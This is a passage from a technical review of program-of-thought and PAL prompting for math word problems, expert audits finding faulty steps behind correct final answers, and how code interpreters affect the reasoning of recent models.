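PoT leads by 8 or 9 points on the word problems but by 24 points on FinQA. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to FinQA's large numbers, often in the millions, which a model easily miscalculates in text. The gap is this wide even though they relaxed FinQA's scoring for chain-of-thought answers, accepting those within 0.1% of the reference.

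Arithmetic alone explains little of PoT's gain on word problems. Wei and colleagues' calculator correction raised the chain-of-thought score on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, an increase about a quarter the size of PoT's. It added 0.6 points each on SVAMP and TabMWP and nothing on AQuA. This control probably understates the role of arithmetic somewhat, because the correction is rigid and misses many calculations, according to Chen and colleagues. They also report no calculator scores for the financial questions, where arithmetic should matter most.

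Voting among chains raised accuracy by 14.9 points on GSM8K but by only 4.0 on FinQA. Chen and colleagues note the weak effect on financial questions without explaining it. It is probably weak because a vote can discard scattered wrong answers only if the right one keeps coming up. If a chain gets a long division right only 2% of the time, 40 chains produce fewer than one correct answer on average, which is usually too few to win a vote. Replacing text with code raised the FinQA score six times as much as voting did.

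Miscalculation cannot be the whole reason, however. Programs don't miscalculate, yet voting among them added only 3.6 points on FinQA, compared with 8.4 on GSM8K. Many of the remaining errors on FinQA presumably recur from sample to sample, as they would if the model kept taking the same wrong number from a table.

The final version of Chen and colleagues' paper, published in 2023, includes results for GPT-4. PoT scored 97.2% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% for chain-of-thought prompting. Zhao and colleagues found no such lead when they tested PAL with GPT-4, so the advantage on easy arithmetic seems to depend on the prompts. PoT's lead on FinQA was much wider, 74.0% to 58.2%, but it still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

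### Variable names, separate steps and types of question

Chen and colleagues tested two variants of the programs, each with one feature removed. In one, the variables were named a, b and c instead of having descriptive names. In the other, the model wrote a single equation.

| Variant | GSM8K | SVAMP | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PoT | 71.6% | 85.2% | 64.5% |
| Without descriptive names | 60.2% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
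| Single equation | 45.8% | 81.9% | 58.9% |

The GSM8K results match those for PAL, whose score also fell sharply with one-line programs and with meaningless variable names. On FinQA, however, a single equation still beats a written chain by 18.5 points, whereas on GSM8K it falls 17 points behind. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that exact calculation is the main benefit on financial questions. On GSM8K, working out the procedure step by step matters more.

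Results from varying the number of worked examples support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues drew three random sets of examples for each prompt length. Going from two examples to eight raised the average GSM8K score from about 58% to 72%, but the FinQA average stayed at 62 or 63%. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of questions in GSM8K. More examples of how to calculate evidently did little to reduce the remaining errors on FinQA.

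Code did not help with every type of problem. Chen and colleagues sorted the AQuA questions by hand into eight types and compared the two methods on each.

| Type of question | Chain | PoT |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations | 20% | 50% |
| Iterative | 40% | 65% |
| Linear equations | 62% | 72% |
| Symbolic | 56% | 66% |
| Combinatorics | 40% | 50% |
| Arithmetic | 88% | 86% |
| Probability | 40% | 38% |
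| Geometry | 20% | 10% |

The test has only 253 questions, so the differences in the last three rows could easily be due to chance. The chains already solved most of the arithmetic questions, which left little for an interpreter to correct. In probability and geometry, the hard part is often deciding what to calculate, and code doesn't make that decision easier. Chen and colleagues also expect PoT to be a poor choice for commonsense questions such as those in StrategyQA.

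### How PoT differs from PAL

PoT and PAL use nearly the same core method. PoT adds SymPy, the zero-shot prompt and the second stage. PAL covers a wider range of tasks, including the counting and table puzzles.

The worked examples also differ. Gao and colleagues reused questions from earlier prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 examples and used a small validation set to choose the best ones for each test. PoT scored about 6 points higher than PAL on SVAMP (85.2% to 79.4%) and on ASDiv, another set of word problems (85.2% to 79.6%). On GSM8K, GSM-Hard and two other tests, the two methods scored within a point of each other. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method is generally better, but the choice of examples could explain the whole difference.

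### What went wrong in 198 failures

Chen and colleagues manually reviewed the 198 wrong answers to numerical questions on TAT-QA, all from programs generated by greedy decoding.

| Finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Value grounding error | 47% | 93 |
| Logic error | 33% | 65 |
| Both | 15% | 30 |
| Answer judged correct after all | 5% | 10 |

The program used at least one wrong value in 62% of the failures and a wrong procedure in 48%, with failures that had both errors counted in each figure. No category covers miscalculation, as one would expect when an interpreter does the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues add that value grounding errors are also common in chains of thought.

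Reading a table is harder for a language model than it may seem, because the model receives it as a line of text for each row, with vertical bars between the columns and a dash for an empty cell. A small invented example, in millions of dollars, would look like this:

```
- | 2019 | 2018
Revenue | 480 | 400
Operating costs | 360 | 320
```

Suppose the question is by what percentage revenue grew from 2018 to 2019. The correct answer is 20%. The following programs illustrate the categories.

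| What the program does | Calculation | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both numbers from the row for costs | (360 − 320) / 320 | 12.5% | Value grounding error |
| Divides by the revenue of the later year | (480 − 400) / 480 | 16.7% | Logic error |
| Makes both mistakes | (360 − 320) / 360 | 11.1% | Both |
| Calculates correctly, but the reference answer is wrong | (480 − 400) / 400 | 20% | Correct after all |

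All four programs run without an error message, and every output is a believable growth rate. The variables in the first program may even be named revenue_2019 and revenue_2018, since Python does not check names against the table. Checking that every number in the program appears in the document would not catch the error either, because 360 and 320 both do. Only comparing the numbers with their row and column labels would reveal it. To find the logic error, the checker has to know that growth is measured against the earlier year.

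The count comes from one model on one test, and Chen and colleagues do not report whether several people classified the programs independently. They also read only programs with wrong answers, so the figures don't show how many programs with right answers were faulty. If the question had been whether revenue rose, a program that read the costs instead would have correctly answered yes and would not have been among the 198.

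A faulty program went unnoticed among the paper's own worked examples for GSM8K. The problem asks how many years it will take Carlos to start earning money from a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant, brings in $10.50 a year and costs $3 a year to look after. The program subtracts the yearly profit of $7.50 in a loop until no cost remains, and returns 12. According to the reference solution, reproduced in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), the tree has only paid for itself after 12 years, so Carlos starts earning in year 13. The loop stops one round too early because it runs only while the remaining cost is above zero, when it should also run at exactly zero.

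Two other examples in the same list are printed with misspelt variable names. One program defines numb_of_chickens and then uses num_of_chickens, so Python would stop with an error, whereas the lemon program would finish normally.

### Training on programs makes failures more uniform

Since the remaining errors lie in what the model writes, an obvious remedy is to train it on correct programs. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions whose numbers had been changed while the solution procedure stayed the same. A model that had learned the procedure should write the same program for every version, changing only the inputs. The test covered 1,121 GSM8K questions with 6,701 altered versions, and 268 MATH questions with 1,513 altered versions.

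Before any training, all six tested models did worse on the altered questions. With chains, GPT-OSS-120B solved 97.3% of the original GSM8K questions but 72.6% of the altered ones. With programs, the scores were 94.6% and 80.1%, so using code reduced the drop from 24.7 points to 14.5. Many of the failing programs ran without an error message but skipped a step, followed the wrong branch or mishandled rounding.

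Changing a number in a question can expose a fault in the program, such as a missing rounding step. Suppose a program finds the minimum number of boxes needed for 40 books, with 10 books per box, by dividing 40 by 10. It returns 4, which is correct because 40 is a multiple of 10. With 45 books, the same program returns 4.5 instead of 5 because it doesn't round up.

Zhou and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on correct Python programs for GSM8K. One version of the training data kept the original names and numbers, and the other replaced them with typed variables such as alice_books to push the models towards the general procedure. The two versions gave almost identical results on GSM8K, so the table shows only the second. All answers come from greedy decoding, and the last three rows count original questions after automatic rounding.

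| GSM8K, with programs | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 83.6% | 88.2% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy on altered questions | 69.2% | 74.6% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Original right, at least one altered version wrong | 431 | 212 | 416 | 272 |
| Original wrong, at least one altered version right | 167 | 87 | 307 | 232 |
| Original and all altered versions wrong | 20 | 48 | 158 | 204 |

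After training, the models more often got every version of a question right or every version wrong. Far fewer questions had a mixture of right and wrong answers, but the number that Llama got wrong in every version more than doubled. Among the questions whose original version Llama failed, the share with no correct answer rose from about 11% to 36%. For Mistral it rose from 34% to 47%. Zhou and colleagues looked at 20 such failures and found that the trained models sometimes repeated one error across all versions and sometimes alternated between a few.

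They summarise the result as consistency without correctness, which is a little too harsh, because both models became 3 to 5 points more accurate on GSM8K, on original and altered questions alike. The gap between original and altered questions hardly changed, going from 14.4 to 13.7 points for Llama and from 8.5 to 7.2 for Mistral. Misunderstanding the procedure does not explain the whole gap. Rounding the answers automatically raised Llama's score on the altered questions from 74.6% to 83.1%. About 8% of the altered GSM8K questions also have wrong reference answers, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing these questions changed the gaps only modestly.

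The benefits did not carry over to other tasks. On MATH, Llama's accuracy on the original questions fell by one to three points after training. The trained models also showed no systematic improvement when they went back to solving GSM8K with written chains of reasoning, so what they learned seems tied to writing programs for this kind of question.

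## Right answers with wrong steps: what expert readers found

Chen and colleagues read only the PoT programs that gave wrong answers. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also had experts read 1,700 solutions with right answers. The experts found errors in the steps leading to 3.5% of the right answers to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those in the hardest set of olympiad problems.

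### 3,400 solutions and their earliest errors

Zheng and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions, each as a single chain. From the GSM8K solutions, they selected 200 with a right final answer and 200 with a wrong one. They selected 500 of each kind from each of the other three sets, for a total of 3,400.

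Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. They ignored later steps because those are hard to judge. If a solution gives x = 2 where x should be 3, the next line may follow correctly from x = 2 and still be false. The annotators also had the reference solutions, since even doctoral students hesitated over some of the problems.

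An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, until three had marked the same step or three had found no error. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total.

| Test | Right answers read | With a faulty step | Share |
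|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The GSM8K figure comes from only seven faulty solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%. Even so, a right answer is a fairly good sign of sound steps on GSM8K, the source of much of the evidence for voting and PAL. On Omni-MATH, right answers come with sound steps only slightly more than half the time.

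The share can rise with difficulty even if models are no more careless on hard problems. Let s be the share of problems that a model solves soundly, and let g be its chance of reaching the right answer through faulty steps on the rest. The faulty share of its right answers is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If 5% of a model's unsound solutions still reach the right answer, and the model soundly solves 90% of an easy test, about 0.6% of its right answers come from unsound solutions. On a hard test where it soundly solves only 10%, that share is 31%. The share on any fixed test should therefore fall as models improve.

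Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had done a similar audit a year earlier in *MR-GSM8K*. Their annotators judged 2,999 solutions that a single 7B model wrote for GSM8K questions and variants of them, including 222 solutions to questions that asked for code. The annotators still read every step when the final answer was right. The published totals are 1,428 correct and 1,571 incorrect solutions, but the incorrect group includes both wrong answers and right answers from flawed reasoning, so we can't use these totals to calculate a rate comparable to the 3.5%.

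### How a wrong step leads to a right answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, print several solutions of this kind in full. In one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to write the cube root of 2 as a nested fraction with positive whole numbers a, b, c and so on, and give the value of b:

∛2 = a + 1/(b + 1/(c + 1/(d + …)))

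| Step in the chain | Correct? |
|---|---|
| ∛2 ≈ 1.25992, so a = 1 | Yes |
| b + 1/(c + …) = 1/(∛2 − 1) | Yes |
| 1/(∛2 − 1) = ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 | Yes |
| ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 ≈ 3.31758 | No, the sum is about 3.84732 |
| The whole-number part is 3, so b = 3 | Right answer, from the wrong sum |

The sum is too low by more than half, but b depends only on its whole-number part, so any value from 3 up to 4 gives the same result. The model then began to check its answer but stopped, writing that the process would repeat similarly. An interpreter would have prevented the error in the sum, whereas a vote would have counted the chain as one more vote for 3.

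Two errors can also cancel out, as in one of the ten duck chains. In other cases every line is true but the argument leaves out a necessary step. One problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model assumed without justification that the expression equals 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle. This gave 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17, which is correct. The model then confirmed that this expression stays within the limits, which shows that 17 is possible, but it declared 17 the maximum without proving that no larger total is possible.

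The missing argument is short. If f(x) is the expression, then a = 2f(0) − 4f(½) + 2f(1), b = −3f(0) + 4f(½) − f(1) and c = f(0). Since these three values of f lie between −1 and 1, |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1, so |a| + |b| + |c| cannot exceed 17.

A model may also guess or remember an answer. For a problem from the AIME competition, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven steps under headings, but they only described what a solver would do, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it. The model calculated nothing, then gave the correct answer, 245. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess would rarely be right, and the model may well have seen the problem in training.

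### What the error rates include

ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error, just as it does a false equation. The annotators did not have to record the type of error, so we cannot tell from the labels how many of the 259 faulty Omni-MATH solutions contain a false statement and how many only leave out an argument. An experienced reader could fill some of those gaps in a line or two.

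The rule for discarding solutions probably pushes the rates down. Suppose two annotators object to the third step, two to the fifth and one to the sixth. All five have found an error, but the solution is discarded because no three chose the same step. Annotators who find a solution sound cannot disagree about where the error is. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the solutions that were eventually labeled sound, compared with 47.8% of those labeled faulty.

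Zheng and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers and mixed twelve models, so the percentages are not any single model's error rate. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a later paper, covers one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on the same four tests. Manual checks of randomly chosen right answers again found more faulty solutions on harder problems, so the pattern does not depend on mixing models.

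ProcessBench also contains single chains rather than winners of a vote, so it doesn't test whether voting selects sounder ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested a score-weighted vote with up to 256 samples per problem. A second model scored every solution, and the answer whose solutions had the highest total score won. Human readers then examined the highest-scoring solution that reached that answer. More samples raised both final-answer accuracy and the share of solutions that were right throughout, but the gap between the two remained. A plain vote has no scores for choosing among the chains that reached the winning answer, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

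Wang, Yang and colleagues found that faulty chains are especially common when a problem counts as solved if any of its samples has the right answer. Bay and Yearick found that almost every GSM8K problem had at least one chain with the right answer, but some of those chains may have reached it by accident. This probably happened less often than on the competition problems that Wang, Yang and colleagues used.

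### Audits of stronger models

The models in ProcessBench date from 2024 or earlier. Later audits suggest that the gap between right answers and sound solutions has narrowed for some of the best models, but the audits' problems and grading rules differ too much to establish a single trend.

The early reasoning models showed no improvement. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. The models gave the right answer to 117 problems (80.1%), but their reasoning was sound for only 58 (39.7%), so about half of the right answers came from faulty solutions.

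None of the 13 right answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had sound reasoning behind it. A solver can sometimes find such an answer by spotting a pattern in small cases, without proving that the pattern always holds, as a sound solution must. The graders rejected a solution if even one step did not follow, which is stricter than many teachers would be.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports large differences between models of the same generation in how often a correct final answer came with a valid proof. The judges were former IMO contestants or people who had reached the last stages of national selection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer scores on 112 recent competition problems. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although both had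 instructions to write out full solutions.

Gemini's 8% loss is small enough for grading mistakes to matter. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is independently wrong with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%. Wrongly rejecting 5% of sound proofs would account for more than half of the loss.

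*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of 2026 models. It looks for shortcuts, which are not quite the same as errors. A solution counts as a shortcut if the model guesses, recalls or searches for the result at the step the problem should test. Doctoral-level experts labelled 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three language models, adjusted to match these labels, then judged 3,528 solutions to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by specialists. The table shows some of the results.

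| Model | Final answer right | Right answers flagged as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

In a separate comparison of successive versions, shortcuts became steadily rarer in the GPT-5 and Gemini Pro series. They also became rarer in Claude Opus up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts and scored lower.

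The rates Ren and colleagues report for the best models on hard problems could be too high or too low. They treat their rates as lower bounds because, in the expert sample, the shortcuts the panel missed outnumbered the sound solutions it wrongly flagged. But that sample contained many shortcuts. The panel missed 39% of them and flagged 17% of the sound solutions. At those error rates, if a model took shortcuts in 10% of its solutions, the panel would flag about 21%. False alarms must be rarer on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

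Ren and colleagues also told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, final-answer accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were right and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. The second drop accounts for 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost, so the instructions suppressed a fair number of sound solutions too, although Ren and colleagues describe that share as almost unchanged.

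*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also reports a shrinking gap between right answers and right reasoning chains, with the smallest gap in the best and largest models. It cites an earlier study that found a gap of about 16 points.

Models are still commonly judged by their final answers, even in research-level mathematics. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 questions from 49 mathematicians and scored only the answers. The best model answered 44 correctly in a single attempt in May 2026 and 91 in September, when the models could also search the web and run code. Under the guidelines, answers were supposed to be impossible to guess, but several questions had very few possible answers. The scoring also did not measure how many of the 91 solutions an expert would accept.

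### When the answer can stand on its own

If someone needs only a number and the number is right, faulty steps don't matter, but they still need to know that it is right. For some problems, they can check the answer directly, regardless of how the model found it.

In one shortcut that Ren and colleagues describe, the model was given a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues object that this search replaces the number theory that the problem should test. That may be a fair criticism of the problem as a measure of skill, but the answer is certainly correct, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. Anyone can confirm the six primes with a computer without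 reading the model's reasoning.

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) applies this idea to unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. Three recent models produced new solutions that passed the check. Any mistakes in their reasoning chains do not affect those results.

Such checks are not always available. Substituting 8x² − 8x + 1 into the earlier problem confirms that a total of 17 is possible, but ruling out 18 takes an argument. Most word problems have no separate check. For example, the only way to confirm that Janet earns $18 is to work it out again. A reader without a reference answer therefore has to judge the answer partly by its steps, so a faulty step matters even if the number is right.

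### When the steps themselves matter

In teaching, the steps often matter more than the answer. A pupil who copies the cube-root solution learns a wrong sum and a check that doesn't test anything. Models also assess pupils' work step by step, a use that *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) discusses. There too, a right answer can hide a misconception. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash detected 83.6% of the cases where pupils had reached a right answer through a misconception, missing about one in six. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) also reports that reasoning models routinely overlook simple flaws planted in solutions with a right answer.

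Expert grades in *QEDBENCH* (2026) show that leading models write nearly flawless university-level proofs when a standard procedure exists, but do worse when they have to search for a suitable construction. Scoring final answers could not have revealed this difference, because a proof has no final answer that could be graded in place of its steps.

Developers also reuse solutions as training data, often keeping every chain whose final answer is right. Guo and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 22 of 52 right answers (42.3%) to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that developers use for this purpose. The paper's text mistakenly gives the faulty share as 57.7%, which is the share with sound reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained on such chains may learn answers without learning how to reach them.

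The experiment with scrambled digits by Li, Cao and colleagues suggests that the damage to final-answer scores may be modest. But a model can learn to write faulty steps while still getting the right answers.

Faulty steps are most likely to cause trouble when someone reuses them for a new question. If a user asked for c instead of b in the cube-root problem, the next step would be to subtract 3 from the sum and take the reciprocal. The correct sum gives 1/0.84732 ≈ 1.18, so c is 1, but the model's sum gives 1/0.31758 ≈ 3.15, which would make c 3.

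## Code interpreters in recent models: better answers, thinner reasoning

The solutions that experts read for ProcessBench contained only text. Many current models can also run Python while they work on a problem, so their solutions mix text with code and its output. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared seven models with and without this tool on 1,000 competition problems. The tool raised average final-answer accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, but among solutions that reached the right answer, those written with the tool left out slightly more of the reasoning. The evidence for this loss is weaker than for the gain in accuracy, and other experiments suggest that running code can make intermediate steps more reliable.

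### From a single program to a loop

In PAL and the basic form of PoT, the model writes one program and the interpreter runs it once. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with later methods in which a model calls tools at several points in a solution. According to *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), researchers first prompted models to do this, then trained them on solutions that contained tool calls. More recently they have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely.

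A model with a built-in interpreter decides for itself when to write code. The software then pauses the model, runs the code and adds the output to the text. The model continues from there, and may write more code or give its answer. If r_t is the text that the model M writes in round t, c_t the code and o_t the output, then

(r_t, c_t) ~ M(question, r_1, c_1, o_1, …, r_{t−1}, c_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

o_t = result of running c_t

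The symbol ~ means the model samples the text and code from its distribution. Basic PAL has one round, and o_1 is the final answer.

The loop gives the model a chance to repair some errors that a single execution would leave in place.

| Fault in the first program | Single execution | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt variable name | Python stops without an answer | The model reads the error message and can correct the name |
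| An equation that gives −3 cows | The answer is −3 | The model can notice that the number is impossible and revise the equation |
| A guessed formula that fails for some cases | The answer may be wrong | The model can test small cases and drop the formula |
| A subtraction that omits Janet's muffins | The answer is $26 | The answer is probably still $26, because the output looks plausible |

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that code can contribute to a correct solution even when it fails to run, because the failure makes the model revise its work. Code that runs but contains a logical flaw can lower performance.

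Training often rewards only the final answer. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026), a solution earns 1 if its answer matches the reference and −1 otherwise. The training software then subtracts the average reward for a group of solutions to the same problem and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each right solution scores about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A complete derivation and a lucky numerical search both score 0.58 if they reach the correct answer, so this reward doesn't favour the derivation. Commercial developers may use other rewards as well.

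### Seven models with and without Python

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built a test called PyMath from 1,679 competition problems, most of them from Omni-MATH. They used GPT-5 to select problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. Two of the authors then checked a random sample of 40. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had placed in this category, which must mean 16 of 21 in a sample this small, so perhaps a quarter of the PyMath problems don't quite belong. The team kept 1,000 problems for evaluation and used the rest for training.

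They compared the solutions on four measures, the last three only for solutions with a right final answer.

| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | The share of problems with the right final answer |
| Preference | GPT-5 compares two solutions to the same problem, one with the tool and one without, and picks the one with less severe errors |
| Missing steps | GPT-5 splits the reference solution into steps and counts the share absent from the model's solution |
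| Step score | A small process reward model scores each step, and the authors combine these scores for the whole solution |

In the results, the first number in each pair is without the tool and the second with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Tool solution preferred | Missing steps | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 41.4% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 45.6% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 88.6 → 85.9 |
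| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 50.9% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 44.0% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 47.3% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 45.4% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 58.6% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 47.6% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 76.7 → 71.1 |

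Most of the gain in accuracy comes from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained 1.3 points on average, and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3. GPT-5 preferred the solutions that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 wrote with the tool, narrowly for o4-mini and by a clear margin for Claude Opus 4. By this measure, the two models that benefited most from the tool did not reason worse with it.

The step score is the weakest of the four measures. Claude Opus 4 accounts for half of the average drop, yet GPT-5 preferred its tool solutions most. GPT-4.1-mini, which solved fewer than a third of the problems, scored highest, and GPT-5, the most accurate model, scored lowest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that models that score steps have difficulty judging long solutions that correct their own earlier steps.

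The count of missing steps is more consistent, since it rose for all seven models. If the tool made no difference and the models were independent, the chance of seven rises would be 1 in 128. But the effect is small. A rise of 2.6 points is about half a step in a 20-step reference solution. Even without the tool, correct solutions lacked nearly half of the reference steps, in many cases probably because they took a different valid route.

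Harder problems may also explain part of the rise. With the tool, o4-mini solved many problems that it could not solve without it. Unless the comparison excludes these, the solutions it wrote with the tool are for harder problems on average, which give it more reasoning to leave out.

Another weakness is the heavy reliance on GPT-5, which selected the problems, judged the pairs and counted the missing steps, and was also one of the seven models under test. When two solutions had equally severe errors, it was told to prefer the one with clearer reasoning. This instruction may favour continuous text over text broken up by code.

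### A numerical search in place of a proof

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the problem tool-induced myopia: access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. The term does not cover using code for an exact calculation within a full derivation.

One of their examples asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two numbers, plus the product of two others, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the smallest number n and first put the two largest numbers on the right. It tried the three ways of pairing the other four and found that one works:

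n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = (n + 4)(n + 5), so n² − 3n − 18 = 0 and n = 6

This gives 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. For the remaining cases, the model wrote a script that tried all 15 ways of splitting the six numbers into pairs for each n up to a limit. The script also found n = 1 and n = 2. The model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions."

The answer is correct, but a search with an upper limit cannot rule out a solution beyond it. The missing argument is short. The right side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The left side is smallest when it uses the four smallest numbers and pairs the lowest of them with the highest, which gives n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The two sides can therefore be equal only if

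n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) ≤ (n + 4)(n + 5), or equivalently (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0

So n is at most 6, and checking n = 1 to 6 settles the problem. The model had already written down both sides of this inequality, but only to solve the equation.

Code could also have completed the proof. Each of the 15 splits allows three choices for the product on the right, giving 45 possible equations, all quadratic in n. A program using SymPy could solve all 45 exactly and so cover every n. The fault in the solution is therefore the arbitrary limit on the search, not the use of code.

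In another example, a chess piece starts in the top-left corner of a 7 × 7 board and moves like a king, but never straight up or down. The problem is to find the most squares it can visit without repeating any. The o4-mini solution correctly states that every move takes the piece to a neighbouring column. It then gives the maximum as 43 without proof and suggests a computer search as one way to find a route that visits 43 squares.

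The proof follows from its remark about columns. The piece alternates between odd and even columns, and the three even columns have 21 squares. Since the piece starts in an odd column, it can visit at most 22 odd-column squares, for a total of at most 43. A search is adequate for the rest of the problem, because a single route with 43 squares proves that 43 is possible.

To see how often code replaced reasoning in this way, the authors read 70 solutions that did badly on all three reasoning measures, ten from each model, and found it in 54.3%. The rate among ordinary solutions is presumably much lower. All 70 solutions came from models using the tool, but Guo and colleagues found that models without one also skip proofs on IMO problems.

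### More tool calls and shorter reasoning

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the solutions by the number of times the model ran code, from 0–3 up to 12 or more. For most models, solutions with more code calls omitted more reference steps, had lower step scores and lost more often to the same model's tool-free solution. The length and complexity of the code made no significant difference.

They interpret the trend as a sign that relying on tools weakens reasoning. But the models chose how often to run code, and they probably ran it more often on hard problems or when an attempt was going badly. Comparing two solutions to the same problem removes some of the effect of difficulty, but it cannot distinguish a harmful tool call from one made because the model was stuck. Claude Opus 4 also fits their interpretation poorly, since it ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 still preferred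 its tool solutions.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern across five tests with open models: solutions that used more computation tended to be wrong more often. The same objection applies here. They also found that models often work out an answer in text first and then run code to confirm it. In those cases, the code checks the answer but doesn't replace any of the reasoning.

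A better test would change the number of calls directly. Lin and Xu (2025) did this for a different purpose in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, where they trained an 8B model to run code earlier. The average rose from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per problem, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition stayed about the same. More calls evidently do not by themselves harm final answers, although the experiment did not measure the quality of the reasoning.

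With the tool, PyMath solutions also contained fewer algebra and arithmetic mistakes, but nearly all the models made more logic errors, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable choices of method. The share of solutions without any error fell. Gao and colleagues' PAL experiments give reason to expect fewer arithmetic errors, but not more errors of the other types. The increase is therefore some of the better evidence that the tool changes how models reason, though it too depends on GPT-5's judgement.

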